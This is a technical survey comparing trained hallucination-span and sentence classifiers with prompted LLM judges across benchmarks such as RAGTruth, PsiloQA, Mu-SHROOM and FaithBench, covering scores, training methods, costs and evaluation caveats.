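The large model's F1 was 79.2 on responses and 58.9 on spans. A version with 150 million parameters scored 76.1 and 55.4. Both beat the fine-tuned Llama on spans. However, a difference of a few points may not mean much, because RAGTruth's published code doesn't include the span scoring and Kovács and Recski had to write their own. The large model was weakest on summaries, where it found only 35% of the gold text. It can process 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU, which no large chat model can match.

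The loss in step 3 is lowest, on average, when p equals the share of similar tokens that the annotators marked. A well-trained classifier therefore estimates which tokens these annotators would mark and how often they would mark them.

### Training a model to reason about spans

Prompted judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4-turbo, partly because newer models reason before they answer. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (2026) tests whether general reasoning ability is enough for RAGTruth or whether a model has to learn to reason about this specific task. Su, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and called the result RL4HS.

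The model reads a source and a response, reasons in text, and lists the hallucinated spans as quotes. It does this several times for each response. The reward R for each attempt is its span F1, or 1 if the gold label and the attempt are both empty. Training then makes attempts with an above-average reward more likely, in proportion to their advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

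This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turned out to favour marking nothing. To see why, suppose the model labels a clean response eight times. Four attempts list nothing and get a reward of 1, and four mark something and get 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so an empty list has an advantage of +1.

On a hallucinated response, four attempts again list nothing and get 0. The four that mark something get 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, because marking the right text is harder and small mistakes lower the score sharply. (*SOPO* describes a short span where being one token off cuts F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.) Here an empty list has an advantage of only −0.47, so across the two responses the model gains more by listing nothing than it loses.

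Su and colleagues saw this happen in training, where precision stayed high while recall fell. To counter it, they multiplied the advantage by 0.5 whenever the response was clean. In the example, this lowers the gain from an empty list to +0.5, which nearly balances the loss of 0.47. Halving the reward on clean responses instead would not help, since the standard deviation would halve too and the advantage would still be +1. For the 7B model, the change raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9. F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9, but training without the change also produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

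SOPO goes a step further. During training, a larger model comments on the detector's mistakes and asks guiding questions without revealing the gold spans. The table gives SOPO's overall figures on the RAGTruth test set, which reuse Su and colleagues' results for the OpenAI models. (Su and colleagues average over the three tasks, so their own overall figures differ slightly.)

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | Span F1 | Marked text relative to gold |
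|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 35.9 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | no | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | no | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 32.8 | 67.7 | 44.2 | 2.1 |
| o3 | no | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 1.4 |
| RL4HS, 14B | yes | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 0.9 |
| LettuceDetect, large | yes | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 0.8 |
| SOPO, 4B | yes | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 0.9 |

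The best prompted judge here, o3, is close to the weaker trained detectors. On Su and colleagues' averages, it scored 51.2 without training on RAGTruth, slightly above the 50.1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset.

GPT-5 found more of the text that annotators marked than any other detector in the table did, but its F1 was lower than that of o3 and even GPT-5-mini because it marked more than twice as much text as the annotators did. Its F1 is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognizes unsupported content. Someone who wants to catch hallucinations and doesn't mind false alarms might prefer GPT-5 to every trained detector in the table.

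Marking too much is only part of the explanation. The untrained Qwen3-4B marked about as much text as the annotators and still scored only 43.6, so many of its marks must be in the wrong places. Fine-tuning the same model on RAGTruth raised its score to 58.7, and SOPO's method raised it to 63.3. For Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning raised the average from 29.4 to 55.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 58.3. These comparisons keep the underlying model the same, so the gains of 15 to 30 points come from training on the dataset.

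It is less clear what the models learn from training. Su and colleagues also let untrained Qwen models answer up to 100 times and kept the answer with the best F1. This best score rose steeply with the number of attempts, especially with reasoning, although reasoning made little difference to a single attempt. The method isn't usable in practice, because picking the best answer requires the gold label. But the result suggests that the untrained models can already produce marks like the annotators' and mainly lack a way to tell which of their answers best matches them.

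Su and colleagues argue that RL4HS learns a systematic and faithful procedure for checking claims, but the reasoning in their example reads more like a learned sense of what annotators mark than like verification, though one example can't settle this. In the example, a restaurant description mentions "catering services", which the business data doesn't list. The untrained model accepts the claim, while RL4HS marks exactly those two words. However, its reasoning repeatedly calls the phrase suspicious, speculates about a typo, and doesn't identify which fields of the data it checked.

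### PsiloQA: labels from GPT-4o in 14 languages

RAGTruth covers three tasks, all in English. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a larger dataset built with almost no human work. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Another 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages, which made them hallucinate often. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and copied the model's answer with tags around the hallucinated words.

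A filter removed examples where the copy, without its tags, no longer matched the original answer, so the gold labels don't contain the copying errors that are a problem for tagging. Further filters removed refusals and questions that were subjective or made no sense without the passage. That left 63,792 examples for training and 2,897 for testing. The labelling cost about $535, compared with an estimated $3,000 for the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

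To check the labels, three people marked 100 of the English test answers. Their marks agreed with one another at an average IoU of 0.77, and their combined marks agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.71.

The strongest detector was mmBERT, a 307-million-parameter multilingual relative of ModernBERT. Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned it as a token classifier using LettuceDetect's settings. The main prompted judge was Qwen2.5-32B with three worked examples in its prompt. Averaged over the 14 languages, mmBERT's IoU was 0.623 and Qwen's was 0.383.

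Rykov and colleagues also report average precision, which is calculated from a ranking of all characters by the detector's score and needs no cut-off. On this metric mmBERT averages 0.75 and Qwen 0.65, a much smaller gap than on IoU, and Qwen leads in German and Chinese. In German, Qwen beats mmBERT by 0.71 to 0.61 on average precision but loses by 0.24 to 0.55 on IoU. Average precision depends less than IoU on exactly where each marked span begins and ends, so part of Qwen's IoU deficit is probably due to imprecise boundaries.

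Another baseline used GPT-4o, which had also written the gold labels. Following a method called FActScore, it split each answer into separate factual claims and checked each claim against the passage. A program then marked the words that appeared mostly in unsupported claims. The average IoU with the gold labels was only 0.24. The reference answer must have helped GPT-4o when it wrote the labels, but the result still shows how much a model's marks can differ when the method for getting from a false claim to the marked words changes.

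PsiloQA's test is partly circular because its scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, and mmBERT was trained on GPT-4o's labels. In English, mmBERT's IoU with GPT-4o's marks is 0.71, the same as that of the three human annotators combined.

### What a trained detector learns besides the task

The annotators of any dataset have habits, such as where they begin and end a span. A trained detector can learn these habits from thousands of examples, but a prompted judge has to guess them. In one RAGTruth example, the source says that the best ultrasound pictures are taken between 24 and 30 weeks, and the response recommends 20 to 32. The gold span is the 58-character phrase "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A judge that marks only "20 and 32" has found the error, but its character F1 is 27. In another RAGTruth example, a response wrongly says "highest 75%", and the gold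 span is just those two words. No short instruction would tell a judge to mark a long span in the first case and a short one in the second.

How often annotators mark a hallucination also varies by task and dataset. In RAGTruth, 29% of the answers to questions contain a hallucination, compared with 69% of the data-to-text responses. In PsiloQA, about 50,000 examples have exactly one hallucinated span, about 14,000 have none, and most spans are shorter than five words. A detector trained on PsiloQA can learn that most answers contain one short span, but three examples in a prompt give a judge little information about how common or how long the spans are.

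Researchers can also adjust a trained detector to a dataset after training. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a fine-tuned ModernBERT that marks only text that scores above 0.68, the cut-off with the best F1 on development data. The prompted judges in these benchmarks get no such adjustment, though GPT-5, which marks too much by RAGTruth's standards, would probably benefit from one.

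Prompts can give a judge some of the annotators' rules, but annotators also make many decisions they don't write down. In RAGTruth's business data, some fields have the value "null", and models often treat this as "no". The annotators counted that as a hallucination, and Niu and colleagues wrote their prompts to match. Without that rule, a judge could reasonably have labeled such cases either way.

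Trained detectors lose much of their lead when they are tested on a task or dataset they weren't trained on. Su and colleagues trained RL4HS on two of RAGTruth's tasks and tested it on the third. The 7B model was then only competitive with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, even though the annotators were the same for all three tasks. On PsiloQA, a LettuceDetect model trained only on RAGTruth averaged an IoU of 0.37, no better than the prompted Qwen.

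These benchmarks show that a developer who has several thousand labelled examples and wants more labels of the same kind should train a small detector. They can't show that the detector is better at recognizing unsupported content, because it could also score higher by imitating the annotators more closely. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving a judge the full annotation guidelines and many examples, or by having people check the text that only the judge marked. The comparisons above do neither, and they include no prompted model newer than GPT-5.

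### Mu-SHROOM, where prompted systems won

The Mu-SHROOM shared task is the best evidence for the opposite view, that prompting can match or beat training. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) organized the task and describe it in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*. For each of 14 languages, they read Wikipedia pages, wrote factual questions about them, and had open-weight models answer. They chose one fluent answer to each question, preferring answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. At least three annotators then compared each answer with Wikipedia and marked the fewest characters that would have to change to make it correct. The gold label contains the characters that more than half of the annotators marked.

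The task differs from RAGTruth in two ways that favour prompting. The organizers released only 50 labelled examples in each of ten languages, and none in Catalan, Czech, Basque or Farsi, so teams that wanted to fine-tune a detector had to make most of their own training data. Teams also had to find their own evidence, because they were checking answers against real-world facts and were given no source text.

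Forty-three teams sent in 2,618 sets of predictions. The official ranking orders the teams by IoU separately for each language.

| Winning team | Languages won, with IoU | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UCSC | Italian 0.78, Catalan 0.72, Finnish 0.64, Swedish 0.64, German 0.62 | Prompted, with retrieval |
| AILS-NTUA | Farsi 0.71, Czech 0.54 | Prompted, after translation into English or Chinese |
| CCNU | Hindi 0.74 | Prompted, with retrieval |
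| iai_MSU | English 0.65 | Retrieval, self-correction and a combination of several outputs |
| YNU-HPCC | Chinese 0.55 | Prompted, with retrieval |
| MSA | Arabic 0.66, Basque 0.61 | Prompted according to the team, fine-tuned according to the organizers |
| ATLANTIS | Spanish 0.53 | Entered both prompted systems and token classifiers |
| Deloitte | French 0.64 | Trained token classifiers, with web search results as input |

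Prompted systems won in ten languages if we count iai_MSU's, whose self-correction step suggests it was prompted. Deloitte's is the only winning system that was clearly fine-tuned. MSA's is hard to classify because the organizers list its method as weakly supervised fine-tuning, but *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes one prompted model that extracts the spans and three others that vote on them.

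The margins were often tiny. ODESIA's *Mu-SHROOM, the Multilingual Shared Task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes* (2025) lists the top three systems for Spanish at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and Vázquez and colleagues generally found no evidence that differences in rank were statistically significant. About 37% of the submissions used prompting, and their IoU scores were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from those of the other submissions. Some prompted systems ranked near the top, but many did badly.

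Retrieved evidence made a much clearer difference. About 53% of submissions used it, and a random submission that did had a 70% chance of beating a random one that didn't, after adjustment for the difficulty of each language. The 70% figure covers trained systems too, so it doesn't show how much retrieval helped the prompted ones. It also relies on what teams reported about their own systems, and many submissions were variants of one another.

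*FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Tufa, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompting did better than fine-tuning, especially when the prompt included references. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports a small test in which added knowledge was important to the prompted system's results. The organizers' baseline, a fine-tuned token classifier that saw only the answer, finished near the bottom. This is little evidence against fine-tuning, since a detector with no evidence to consult can't check whether a date is right.

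Better chat models also helped. Submissions that used a DeepSeek model had a 78% chance of beating one that didn't. The corresponding figure was 66% for Claude and 42% for BERT and similar small encoders.

Mu-SHROOM's results therefore don't contradict RAGTruth's. The trained detectors in RAGTruth outperformed prompted judges after training on about 15,000 responses marked by the same annotators. In Mu-SHROOM, at most 50 examples per language were available for training, and prompted systems with good evidence usually came first. Training on data that teams made themselves narrowed the gap. SmurfCat, a team that included several of PsiloQA's creators, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on an early version of that dataset. The team placed in the top five in seven languages and never finished below tenth.

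Prompted systems did less well on the competition's second score, a rank correlation between the probability that a system gives each character and the share of annotators who marked it. A judge that returns plain marks gives only zeros and ones. ATLANTIS won in Spanish even though its correlation was 0.01. Several teams avoided this problem by imitating a group of annotators. Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues, in *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, gave several models three different prompts each and merged their marks into probabilities, and CCNU gave its models different roles and sources of knowledge. On average, prompted submissions still scored slightly lower on this measure than the others. Even the leading teams, whatever their method, missed at least a fifth of the hallucinated spans.

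## Sentence labels: prompting against fine-tuned classifiers

When the unit is a sentence, a program can split the text before the judge sees it. The judge then decides only whether each sentence contains a hallucination. It doesn't have to copy the hallucinated text or locate its boundaries, so sentence scores come closer to measuring only how well it judges content. On this easier task, prompted judges do about as well as fine-tuned classifiers, and the strongest ones usually do better. Scores in this section are in percent.

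### From tokens to sentences on image descriptions

Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, tried both tasks on M-HalDetect, a dataset of image descriptions generated by a model called InstructBLIP. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, created the dataset by asking people to mark the parts of the descriptions that don't match the image.

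Whitehead and colleagues first asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to label tokens, but had difficulty getting reliable predictions. They compared this to GPT-3's trouble with marking names. They gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the labels were hard to match to the text or were on the wrong words.

They then asked the same models to label whole sentences, with one worked example in the prompt. They compared these models with a classifier that Gunjal and colleagues had fine-tuned for this task and with their own token classifier, built on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if the token classifier marked any span in it, as in the sentence-level scores of SHAM-Bench.

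| Model | Method | Weighted F1 on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 79.57 |
| Classifier from Gunjal and colleagues | fine-tuned on sentences | 78.37 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | fine-tuned on tokens | 74.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted | 73.16 |

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean sentences, weighted by the number of sentences of each kind. This makes the scores look high. If 70% of sentences were clean, a judge that labeled every sentence clean would score about 58.

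GPT-4o's lead of 1.2 points over the fine-tuned classifier is only weak evidence that it labels sentences better. But the classifier was trained on thousands of labels by the same annotators, while GPT-4o was given one example. On RAGTruth's spans, training on the annotators' labels gave an advantage of 15 points or more.

The token classifier was also poor at finding exact spans, with an F1 of 31.52 when a match required an IoU of at least 0.5. This score is strict because it averages over hallucinated and clean spans, and one false mark in the middle of a clean span splits it into two pieces that are each too short to match. When Whitehead and colleagues gave the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 the annotators' boundaries, so that it only had to label each span, its weighted F1 was 81.58. The two scores use different averages, but most of the 50-point gap probably comes from errors in finding the boundaries.

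Extra training data helped only when human labels were scarce. Whitehead and colleagues took image descriptions whose phrases were already linked to parts of the image, and used a text-only model to replace some of the phrases with plausible alternatives. The model had no access to the image, so its replacements were usually wrong, which made it easy to produce examples of hallucinations. Training on these examples first raised span F1 from 17.98 to 25.30 when only 500 human-labelled descriptions were available. With 10,000, the extra training made no difference to the 13B model.

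### Newer models still struggle with spans in images

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are now old, and later tests got usable tags from chat models. In *MHALO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to tag the hallucinated words in a response. The benchmark includes 500 descriptions from M-HalDetect, and GPT-4o returned properly tagged text for all of them. A suitable format may therefore have solved part of the problem that Whitehead and colleagues encountered. But GPT-4o's span F1 on these descriptions was only 33, compared with 47 for a small detector that Cai and colleagues trained.

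*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with newer models and a slightly different version of the score, which again requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Its detector, HalluScope-8B, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Model | Span F1 on M-HalDetect | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 13.7 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.3 | 42.2 |
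| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 36.5 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 41.6 | 47.8 |
| HalluScope-8B, fine-tuned | 45.3 | 57.6 |

GPT-5 and both Gemini models followed the format every time, so their low scores come from marking the wrong text or the wrong amount of it. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

HalluScope-8B's average lead comes mostly from two sets of mathematical problems, where Cai and colleagues had inserted errors into correct solutions. HalluScope's training data also contains inserted errors, some of them in problems from the same two sources. On the two datasets of image descriptions marked by people, HalluScope-8B beat the best prompted model by only 0.4 and 3.7 points. Some of that lead is due to where the marked spans begin and end. Jin and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 Pro tends to extend its marks to neighbouring words, and on a score that is more lenient about partial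 matches, Gemini was slightly ahead on M-HalDetect, by 48.4 to 47.2.

Prompted models also mark hallucinations in text that has none. Cai and colleagues computed an F1 for recognizing responses without hallucinations. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 29.7, the best of the leading chat models they compared, while their trained detector averaged 39.0.

*ZINA* (2026) reports another trained detector for image descriptions that outperformed GPT-4o.

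### How MiniCheck learns to check a sentence

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trains small text classifiers to judge faithfulness, that is, whether a document supports a sentence. The best has 770 million parameters.

A single sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for them can be spread over the document. In one example, a summary states that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour and accepts the point about weather. One of the sentence's four facts is therefore unsupported, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

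Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect, so Tang and colleagues generated training examples with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One method starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. Suppose one of them is "The company moved to Oslo in 1987."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The company moved to Oslo when its founder retired" and "The founder retired in 1987."
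3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences. The claim and this document form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. Without the retirement date, the year of the move no longer follows, so the same claim with this document forms an unsupported example. GPT-4 also checks that the missing fact can't be inferred from the remaining sentences.

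The same claim appears with both labels, so the classifier can't learn to predict the label from the claim's wording. Tang and colleagues also pair the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts, so the classifier has to detect which fact is missing.

The other method starts from a real document, because invented ones may be unrealistic. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and a program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. Together the methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset for testing whether one text follows from another.

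To check a sentence c against documents D₁, D₂ and so on, the classifier computes a score M(Dⱼ, c) between 0 and 1 for each document. The sentence counts as supported if

maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5.

A sentence needs only one supporting document, but if its evidence is split between two, it fails unless someone joins the documents first.

### Small classifiers against chat models

Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labeled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences they accept and the share of unsupported sentences they reject. A checker that flags every sentence scores 50%, however common hallucinations are.

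| Checker | Method | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompted | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770M | fine-tuned | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | prompted | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore, 355M | fine-tuned | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | prompted | 69.6 | $4.75 |

This comparison is fairer than the ones on marked spans because MiniCheck did not train on labels from the benchmark's annotators. It still came within a point of GPT-4. However, GPT-4 wrote and checked much of MiniCheck's training data, so MiniCheck may be best understood as an inexpensive copy of GPT-4's judgment on this task.

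LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added RAGTruth and newer chat models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck trained on data from Llama-3.1-405B ranked first. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4 on its *Bespoke MiniCheck* page.

Chat models outperform fine-tuned classifiers on harder claims and with better prompts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7B MiniCheck with 12 general-purpose models on claims from 14 datasets. The measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt and 85.4 without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 without examples, and MiniCheck scored 81.2.

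The ranking depends on the labels. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models after Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims. They reviewed a label only if at least one of four chat models had disagreed with it, so the corrections may favour chat models somewhat.

The gap varies with the kind of claim. SciFact contains scientific claims, CoverBench contains claims about complex material such as financial tables, and Hover contains claims that require facts from several places.

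| Checker (macro F1) | AggreFact datasets | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, nine examples | 81.0 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| ClearCheck, 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck is close to the much larger models on ordinary claims but falls well behind on CoverBench and Hover. Seo and colleagues trained the ClearCheck classifier partly on 25,200 synthetic claims, each requiring facts from several documents. Trained without those claims, the same model scored 58.5 on CoverBench and 75.6 on Hover, so suitable training data can close part of the gap.

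### FaithBench and the choice of hard cases

Average scores don't show how well detectors do on difficult cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 750 such cases in *FaithBench*, using ten models' summaries of 75 passages. They looked for passages where five popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. People then marked the hallucinated spans, and the worst mark in a summary determined its label.

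The best detector's balanced accuracy was 62.3. GPT-4o scored 56.2 when asked a simple question about the whole summary, and the best version of MiniCheck scored 55.2. These scores look very low, since guessing scores 50.

GPT-4o's low score is partly a result of how Bao and colleagues chose the cases. If two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right. On a dataset of only such cases, their accuracies would average 50%, however good they were on everything else. Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of the five detectors for choosing cases, so its score doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary summaries.

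MiniCheck and OpenAI's o1-mini were not among the five, and o1-mini reached only 61.2, so these summaries are hard for other detectors too. For nine of the 13 detectors whose errors Bao and colleagues analyzed, more than 70% of the mistakes were clear and harmful hallucinations that the detector missed. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo made the opposite mistake and flagged far too many responses, so users can't correct for prompted judges' errors by assuming they always lean the same way.

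### Sensitivity to the prompt, the examples and the threshold

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges with three published prompts on four summary datasets, including FaithBench. With the prompt from the RAGAS tool, the judge checks a list of claims taken from the summary. With the other two, from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark and a paper by Luo and colleagues, it assesses the summary as a whole.

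| Judge (balanced accuracy) | RAGAS prompt | FACTS prompt | Luo prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |

The 7B MiniCheck averaged 73.5 on whole summaries. Qwen2.5-72B beat it with one prompt and lost to it by 6 points with another, so a comparison with only one prompt is weak evidence of which model is better. The differences between prompts are even larger on single datasets. On meeting summaries, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.8 with the FACTS prompt and 83.4 with the Luo prompt.

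No prompt is best everywhere. On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that the Luo prompt beat the FACTS prompt for all four OpenAI models they tested. Tamber and colleagues, who modified both prompts and left out the borderline summaries, found that the FACTS prompt did better for GPT-4o and o3-mini. Splitting summaries into claims gave the best result in Bao and colleagues' test but lowered GPT-4o's average in the table.

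On RAGTruth's summaries, prompting GPT-4o worked better than HHEM-2.1-Open, a 110-million-parameter classifier whose training data included RAGTruth. GPT-4o scored between 75.7 and 85.1, depending on the prompt, while HHEM scored at most 67.7. On RAGTruth's spans, fine-tuned detectors usually beat prompting, but most of the detectors that did well there are much larger than HHEM.

Annotated examples can help a judge more than a better prompt. Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini nine annotated summaries of a passage before it judged a tenth. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0, compared with at most 68.8 without the examples. Some of the gain may come from learning what these annotators count as a hallucination. But different models often make the same mistake about a passage, so the examples may also mark the very mistake the judge has to find. To use this method on a new passage,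 someone would first have to annotate several summaries of it.

Users can adjust a fine-tuned classifier by changing its threshold rather than a prompt. Raising MiniCheck's threshold above 0.5 makes it reject more sentences, which suits users who worry more about missed hallucinations than false alarms. Small changes have little effect because most such classifiers give scores near 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues used 0.5 throughout and found that choosing a separate threshold for each dataset led to similar conclusions.

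The evidence can matter more than any of these settings. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, keeping the prompt the same and changing the evidence. Accuracy was 87.3% with the correct evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with passages from a keyword search. The sample is small, and the first two figures differ by only four claims, but the model got 27 fewer claims right with the search results than with no evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the drop was smaller, from 69.1% to 60.0%. A model that scores well with a supplied source may therefore do worse when the system has to find its own.

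### What each judgment costs

At the prices in the LLM-AggreFact table, a dollar bought about 120 checks from GPT-4 and 54,000 from MiniCheck. The difference matters because one response can need many checks. Tang and colleagues give the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks, which would cost between $1 and $2 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck.

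These are 2024 prices, and a user can reduce the cost of a chat model by asking about all sentences in one prompt. LLM-AggreFact puts the cost of running its whole benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with smaller models on a user's own hardware. The larger MiniCheck costs more to run than the one in the table. Bespoke Labs reports that the 7B MiniCheck takes about 200 milliseconds per check on one GPU.

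A strong chat model is worth the money for checking a few important documents. But a small classifier is usually more sensible for a system that checks every sentence of every response, unless the claims require reasoning over several sources.

### What a sentence label leaves out

The label doesn't show which words are wrong, so a reader of the airline summary would have to check all four facts, although three are correct. It also doesn't give a correction or show how many errors there are, since a sentence with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

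Jin and colleagues measured how much this kind of detail helps a model correct itself. Over four rounds, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B feedback on its answers to questions about images and let it try again.

| Feedback | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.8 |
| A general warning that the answer may be wrong | 76.8 |
| Marked spans | 77.6 |
| Marked spans with the type of error | 79.4 |
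| Marked spans, types, explanations and suggested corrections | 81.2 |

Marked spans added less than a point over the general warning, and explanations and corrections added more. But on longer image descriptions, the general warning raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 54.2% to 64.4%, while feedback with marked spans lowered it slightly, to 53.1%. A sentence label is more specific than a general warning and less specific than a marked span, so its effect may lie in between, but Jin and colleagues did not test sentence labels.

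Splitting a sentence into facts and checking each one can recover some of the detail. Tang and colleagues suggest this for MiniCheck, which can't show where in a sentence the error is. It takes two to four times as many checks, and it lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy from 74.7 to 73.3, while GPT-4's rose by only 0.3 points. The facts also reword parts of the sentence, so a program that highlights the wrong words still has to match each fact to the original text, which can reintroduce location errors.

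## Tests across tasks and on code and tool output

In most of the comparisons so far, the trained detector was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. Deployed detectors rarely have this advantage, because their texts come from other models and other tasks. In tests on several datasets, a prompted judge usually beats detectors trained on other kinds of data and loses to detectors trained on the same kind. The reason is harder to identify because a new dataset changes the task, the annotators and the share of hallucinated text all at once. All scores in this section run from 0 to 1.

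### The same detectors on six tasks

Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench from six datasets with human annotations. It has 6,461 test examples from six tasks: open questions, questions about supplied passages, data-to-text, biographies, summaries and translations. The biographies and the answers to open questions came without a source, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve evidence for them.

The prompted judge is GPT-5-mini with reasoning. Its prompt contains four worked examples and an instruction to quote each unsupported span, keeping the spans as short as possible. The other detectors include the Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth, a ModernBERT token classifier trained on the English part of PsiloQA, and LettuceDetect. Another, FAVA, was trained on correct text into which a model had inserted errors. MiniCheck and AlignScore label only sentences.

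| Detector | Span F1 | Standard deviation between tasks | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth Llama | 0.518 | 0.19 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.07 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.482 | 0.21 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.15 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA classifier | 0.239 | 0.12 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | – | – | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | – | – | 0.595 |

GPT-5-mini scores highest on sentences and a close second on spans, where its scores vary least from task to task. Results differ more sharply on the separate datasets.

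| Dataset | Hallucinated words | PsiloQA classifier | LettuceDetect | RAGTruth Llama | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.053 | 0.695 | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 4% | 0.089 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.528 |
| RAGTruth, answers | 4% | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| Translations | 14% | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.435 |
| FAVABench, open questions | 14% | 0.210 | 0.242 | 0.327 | 0.260 |
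| FaithBench, summaries | 15% | 0.225 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 23% | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| Mu-SHROOM, open questions | 33% | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.642 |
| Older summaries | 47% | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.357 | 0.514 |

The RAGTruth Llama averages 0.78 on the three RAGTruth sets, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5-mini. On the other six sets, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46, ahead of the RAGTruth Llama (0.37), LettuceDetect (0.36) and the PsiloQA classifier (0.35).

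The Llama's overall lead therefore depends on how much of SHAM-Bench comes from RAGTruth. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the examples, but the overall score is a plain average of the six tasks, so the 152 biographies count as much as the 3,640 summaries. Two of the tasks and a quarter of the summaries come from RAGTruth, so its examples carry about 37% of the weight in the overall score.

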